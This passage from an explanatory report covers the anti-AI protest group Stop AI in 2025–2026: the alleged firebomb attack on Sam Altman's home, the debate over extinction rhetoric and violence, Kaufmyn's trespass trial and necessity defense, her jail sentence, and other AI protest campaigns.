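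Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama was never a member. According to the group, he joined its public online forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after getting a firm yes, the group said. Nobody outside Stop AI has confirmed this exchange, but the group is somewhat less likely to have invented it because it admits contact with him.

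Moreno-Gama had a longer connection with PauseAI. He had been on its Discord server for two years and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI considers none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "we are close to midnight" and that it was time to act. Elmore said that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organize, and that he never had an official role.

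Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5 to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reports. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) also charges him in federal court with attempted destruction of property and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. His lawyers say he was in "an acute mental health crisis" and call the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

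### The argument over extinction talk

Weiss-Blatt thinks the two cases have a common cause. She argues that if human extinction is close, almost any sacrifice looks small by comparison, so young, anxious followers looking for a purpose may conclude that violence is justified, even if nobody tells them so. She told Goldman that Elmore, for example, never advocates violence but raises "the stakes about doom".

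Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is what Stop AI's founders said before Kirchner broke with the group. Kirchner said on Sherman's podcast that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people, and the podcast promoted the episode with his line "I'm willing to DIE for this". The group said its blockades were an attempt to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Most people believe force is justified to stop a murder in progress, so someone who takes the accusation literally needs a strong separate reason to remain nonviolent. Weiss-Blatt also saw the danger early, asking on Twitter in December 2024 whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

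Neither case clearly fits that prediction. The only violence Kirchner has been accused of was against a colleague, in an argument over money. Moreno-Gama's writings suggest that he worried about AI, but they don't show where the worry came from or whether it would have led to violence without the crisis his lawyers describe. His history is evidence against the theory that Stop AI's lawbreaking led to violence, because he spent far longer in the chat server of a group that forbids lawbreaking. It isn't evidence against the view of Weiss-Blatt, who blames a message that both groups share.

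Altman also blamed words for the attack, but he meant an article about him rather than the protesters' statements. KQED reports that he wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" in a passage about the "incendiary" article, probably a critical one in The New Yorker.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warns against treating all these groups as one. He distinguishes people who want to destroy technology violently from people who campaign for regulation or a pause. Stop AI fits neither description exactly, because it breaks the law in pursuit of a permanent ban, but it is clearly on the peaceful side. Lubrano also thinks that ignoring such groups can breed resentment. His example is the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, he says, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints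 about machines. One historical case is weak evidence for that claim, and nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama's grievances came from being ignored.

Sizemore told Goldman that the attack made Stop AI's work more important, because nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". Most members have protested for months or years without hurting anyone, which supports her point. Kirchner also had colleagues in the group who noticed a change in him and raised the alarm, unlike someone who held the same beliefs alone. But he had been doing nonviolent work for more than a year when he allegedly gave up on it, and Moreno-Gama found the forum, learned its rule and left. Organizing may still have kept other people from violence, but there would be no reports of the attacks it prevented.

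Weiss-Blatt's theory has the reverse problem. Reporters looked into these two men because one was accused of threats and the other of a firebombing. Many other people heard the same warnings and did nothing violent, and nobody has counted them. To estimate how much the warnings raise the risk of violence, researchers would need to compare people who heard them with similar people who didn't. Violence is so rare that both groups would have to be very large.

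Campaigners also can't decide what to say by considering only the risk of violence. Weiss-Blatt considers the extinction warnings misleading, so she thinks they don't justify even a small risk of violence. Kaufmyn believes the warnings and thinks hiding them would be dishonest. Ellen's request is easier for both to accept, because a campaign can warn that AGI might kill everyone without giving a date it can't support.

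## The subpoena to Sam Altman, the trial and the jail sentence, November 2025 to late 2026

When Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, he, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were about to stand trial for trespassing and other misdemeanors at OpenAI. According to KQED, they were fighting the charges to draw attention to their cause, and Stop AI said the trial would be the first in history in which "a jury of normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

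The two men also faced charges over the 2024 blockades. Kaufmyn's four charges all came from the protest of February 22, 2025.

### The subpoena and the delays

In November 2025, a member of the defense team served Altman with a subpoena, a legal order to appear as a witness, while he was onstage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Reichstadter said Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

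Altman was unlikely to put it that way, but his testimony could still have helped the defense. Kaufmyn liked to cite Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". If OpenAI's chief executive had repeated that under oath, jurors would have had difficulty dismissing the defendants' fear as eccentric, although it would not have helped the defendants explain why chaining a door was the right response.

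Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF, which does not give the reason. Members had blamed the loss on Kirchner, who missed the November hearing. His absence may have hurt their case, but Evangelista did not quash the subpoena that day. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when the trial began. Reports of the verdict do not mention any testimony from Altman.

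At the November 21 hearing, the court moved the trial to December 5. It then postponed the trial again, to January 29.

On December 4, the day before the second of those dates, Reichstadter went back to OpenAI's headquarters to protest, as he had announced on X on December 3. After his earlier arrest, a judge had ordered him to stay away from the company's premises, and police arrested him again for allegedly violating that order. He was still in San Francisco County Jail the next day, held without bond, so he could not pay to get out. This was close to the plan Ellen had announced for the October 2024 blockade.

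When the trial finally went ahead in 2026, Kaufmyn was tried alone, becoming the first Stop AI member to face a jury in San Francisco. Kirchner was still missing and had a warrant out for his arrest, which probably explains his absence. Reichstadter's absence is harder to explain, because he was free by then and spoke at the press conference an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court. The court may have separated his case because it covered more blockades or because of the December arrest, or he may have reached an agreement with prosecutors. Neither Gazetteer SF nor the district attorney's office has explained why Kaufmyn was tried alone or how the men's cases ended.

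### Necessity and the chained door

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defense that doesn't dispute any part of the crime. Ellen had hoped in 2024 that the same defense would win the founders' case.

California has a standard text that judges use to explain the defense to jurors, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). It lists six things that the defendant must prove. Each has to be more likely than not, which is much easier than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but a defendant who fails on one of them loses the defense. Here is how each would apply to chaining the door of a closed office:

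1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil. Human extinction is easily bad enough, so the difficulty is the word "emergency". The notes to the instruction place the harm in the immediate future. Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk within one to three years, and Reichstadter argued that nobody knows which day will be the last chance to act. A judge could take both seriously and still doubt that three years is an emergency.
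2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative. Police had offered the protesters one on the spot, the public sidewalk a few feet away.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided. This is easy for the defense, since the prosecution's account of the protest mentions nobody trapped or injured.
4. The defendant actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm. Kaufmyn's fear of extinction seems sincere, but she also had to believe that blocking the door was necessary to prevent it. Blocking a closed office makes sense mainly as publicity, so she would have had to think that this kind of publicity was necessary.
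5. A reasonable person would have believed the same. An expert can persuade jurors that the danger is real. They may then still wonder what a chain on a closed office does about it.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency. Nobody has suggested that Kaufmyn did.

Judges often refuse protesters the necessity defense because legal alternatives remain. The Climate Litigation Database describes a typical case, in which people protested against gas pipelines near the Indian Point nuclear plant in New York. The town justice reportedly rejected their defense because they had not exhausted other means, such as writing letters or taking part in the regulatory process.

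The defendants answer that no legal route would stop the companies in time. California law leaves some room for this, since the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway CA3* quotes an earlier ruling under which necessity can apply when there is no time to turn to the authorities or when doing so would be futile. But people on the losing side of almost any political dispute can say that the authorities won't listen, so accepting this as futility would excuse lawbreaking for a great many causes. It was also hard for Stop AI to argue that illegal blockades were the adequate method, because neither they nor letters and placards had produced a ban on AGI.

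California courts don't allow a necessity defense for protesters who interfere with someone else's exercise of a constitutional right. The rule comes from a 1991 case about demonstrators at an abortion clinic. It probably would not have settled Kaufmyn's case, because it is less clear that chaining an AI company's door interferes with a constitutional right.

The judge decides whether jurors can consider a necessity defense. In California, the judge must give the instruction if the defendant asks for it and has substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find that the defense more likely than not applies. Federal courts on the West Coast have a similar test. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* requires evidence that, read as favorably to the defendant as possible, would establish every element of the defense. Under either test, the judge can keep the defense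 from the jury if evidence for even one element is missing.

The available accounts of Kaufmyn's trial do not establish whether the jury was instructed on the necessity defense. Before the trial, Kaufmyn was still talking about what would happen "if we get the necessity defense". Afterward, the Israeli news site ynet reported that the jury had not been persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law (*הראשונה בעולם* ["First in the world"], 2026). That suggests jurors considered the question, but it could also be a loose description of a guilty verdict.

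Another clue is that the defense chose Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as its expert witness. A trespassing trial probably wouldn't need him unless the danger of AI was relevant to the defense. However, a judge can hear the evidence for necessity and then decide that it isn't enough to put to the jury.

The reports do not describe what Russell told the jurors either. He also testified in 2026 before a different jury in an unrelated case, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to SecurityWeek, he said there that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead.

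Whether the trial fulfilled Stop AI's promise depends on this missing detail. If the judge gave the instruction, twelve ordinary people considered the extinction argument and decided that it did not excuse chaining a door. They could have reached that verdict even if they believed everything Russell said about the danger. If the judge refused it, the jurors had to decide only whether Kaufmyn had committed the offenses, which she more or less admitted.

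### The verdict and the sentence

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced on June 9, 2026, that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. One of the counts was refusing to disperse at a riot, though none of the accounts describes anything like a riot.

Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", according to Mishaan, quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Her statement is the main evidence for the dismissal, though Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) supports it indirectly by listing only the other three convictions. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* still listed interference with a business among the charges while Kaufmyn was in jail, perhaps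 because it relied on the district attorney's announcement.

Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail. Mishaan explained that Kaufmyn would serve only seven, starting on August 14, because each day in jail counts as two. Kaufmyn also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service.

The stay-away order may restrict Kaufmyn more than the week in jail. She can no longer protest from the sidewalk that police offered her in February 2025, because most of it is presumably within 20 yards of the building. Mishaan said she would challenge the order at the next court date. Reports of the sentence do not mention an appeal against the convictions, though there may have been one.

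Kaufmyn's sentence was light, given that she could have received up to a year and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Jenkins's office had also prosecuted people who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in April 2024 to protest the war in Gaza. *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that seven of them received 30-day sentences and $1,000 fines in August 2026. Their longer sentences are not surprising, because their convictions included false imprisonment of trapped commuters. Prosecutors had offered most of the other bridge protesters fines and community service instead of a trial.

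Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That describes the bridge protest better than a sit-in at a closed office. Her announcement doesn't identify anyone the chain endangered. A stronger argument for the prosecution is that police gave the protesters a lawful place to stand and they refused to move.

Kaufmyn said she was surprised by the verdict after Russell's testimony. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she told supporters. She maintained that she was not the one who belonged in jail, though she had said before the trial that she would accept the consequences.

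The Human Rights Research Center condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment and asked the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*). The protest was nonviolent, as the center said, but the court punished her for blocking a door and refusing to leave, not for her views on AI. It is fair to ask whether that deserves jail when community service was available.

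### Which stages the press covered

The subpoena and Kirchner's disappearance later that month both made national headlines, and reporters came to hear his co-defendants speak before the November 21 hearing. The attack on Altman's home in April 2026 drew more attention, including a profile of Stop AI and PauseAI in Fortune (2026).

On the morning the trial began, Stop AI held a press conference at City Hall, and only one outlet, Gazetteer SF, attended. Kaufmyn said she had little time to tell reporters because the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday. She added that many people were probably watching online. The verdict received some local coverage, including a Local News Matters report based on the district attorney's announcement.

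Outlets in several countries covered the story after Kaufmyn went to jail. International Business Times UK published *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) on August 18, and ynet in Israel and Al Bawaba in the Middle East ran reports the same day. Democracy Now!, an American news program, broadcast a phone call from Kaufmyn in jail. She warned that AI systems might take control and kill everyone, but spent much of the call on surveillance, job losses and Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

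Kaufmyn may be the first person sentenced to jail for protesting AI. Most of this coverage presented her as the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had been in jail the previous December, awaiting trial for protesting at OpenAI. Al Bawaba called her conviction the first for anti-AI activity, which would be difficult to check.

Stop AI went to court to be heard, but reporters came for a celebrity ambushed onstage, a missing man, a firebomb and a retired teacher in jail. An expert testified at the trial, and the defense had planned to make its case there in detail, but the public record is so thin that the main legal question remains unanswered. Kaufmyn's week in jail did give her a larger audience than any press conference had. That fits Stop AI's original theory that punishment attracts attention, although people mostly paid attention to the punishment itself.

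### The turn to City Hall

Stop AI announced the sentence at another City Hall press conference, with a crowd of about 20. The group was already moving its protests away from AI companies. Kaufmyn said of the politicians inside, "They're the ones that need to stop those companies."

Kaufmyn hoped to persuade all of San Francisco's supervisors, who make up the city's legislature, and especially the board's president, Rafael Mandelman. She knew him from City College of San Francisco, where she had taught and organized workers while he sat on its governing board. She also said she would keep organizing from jail.

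Turning to the supervisors makes practical sense, since the court has ordered Kaufmyn away from OpenAI and they are easier to meet than Altman. But a city legislature cannot impose a national ban, let alone the permanent international one Stop AI demands. It could probably offer at most a resolution, some local restrictions and a little political respectability. Lobbying the supervisors also weakens the claim that the group has no legal alternative, though Kaufmyn could answer that she is trying everything, including routes she expects to fail.

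### Other campaigns in 2026

Many other people protested against AI companies in 2026, with various demands. On August 10, four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, students occupied OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington for two hours. Authorities removed 13 of them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The students used much the same tactic as Stop AI, but Common Dreams (2026) reported different concerns: jobs, clean drinking water and the AI industry's spending on elections. It is unclear whether they wanted to halt advanced AI.

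A new organization called Irreplaceable did call for a freeze on AI development, so that the public and Congress could set rules. This is closer to PauseAI's position than to a permanent ban. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions launched Irreplaceable in August, and on October 20 it held rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people attended the one outside OpenAI in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Stop AI draws about as many people to its own protests, but it has never organized events in so many cities.

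Other campaigners preferred marches. PauseAI UK claims in *One year of PauseAI UK* to have co-organized the largest AI protest in the world. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign called people to Washington to march for an international treaty against superintelligence, a demand almost as strong as Stop AI's. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest over military AI outside OpenAI's headquarters, where people chanted "Quit your job!" at the company's employees.

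ControlAI, an advocacy group that briefs lawmakers, also wants to prohibit superintelligence. In *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, the group asks the public to act in support of a ban. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, as building a nuclear bomb is. This is close to Stop AI's goal, but ControlAI pursues it through meetings and testimony to Congress.

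None of these campaigns is known to have credited Stop AI. That is only weak evidence that Stop AI didn't influence them, because a group that lobbies lawmakers has good reason not to praise people who break the law, especially after the lockdown at OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home. But Irreplaceable's founders came from established movements that knew how to organize protests long before Stop AI existed.

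Democracy Now! played Kaufmyn's call from jail just before interviewing Leahy about the dangers of AI, but he did not mention her or Stop AI. He said the biggest obstacle was awareness, and that most people he talked to in Congress had not heard about the problem.
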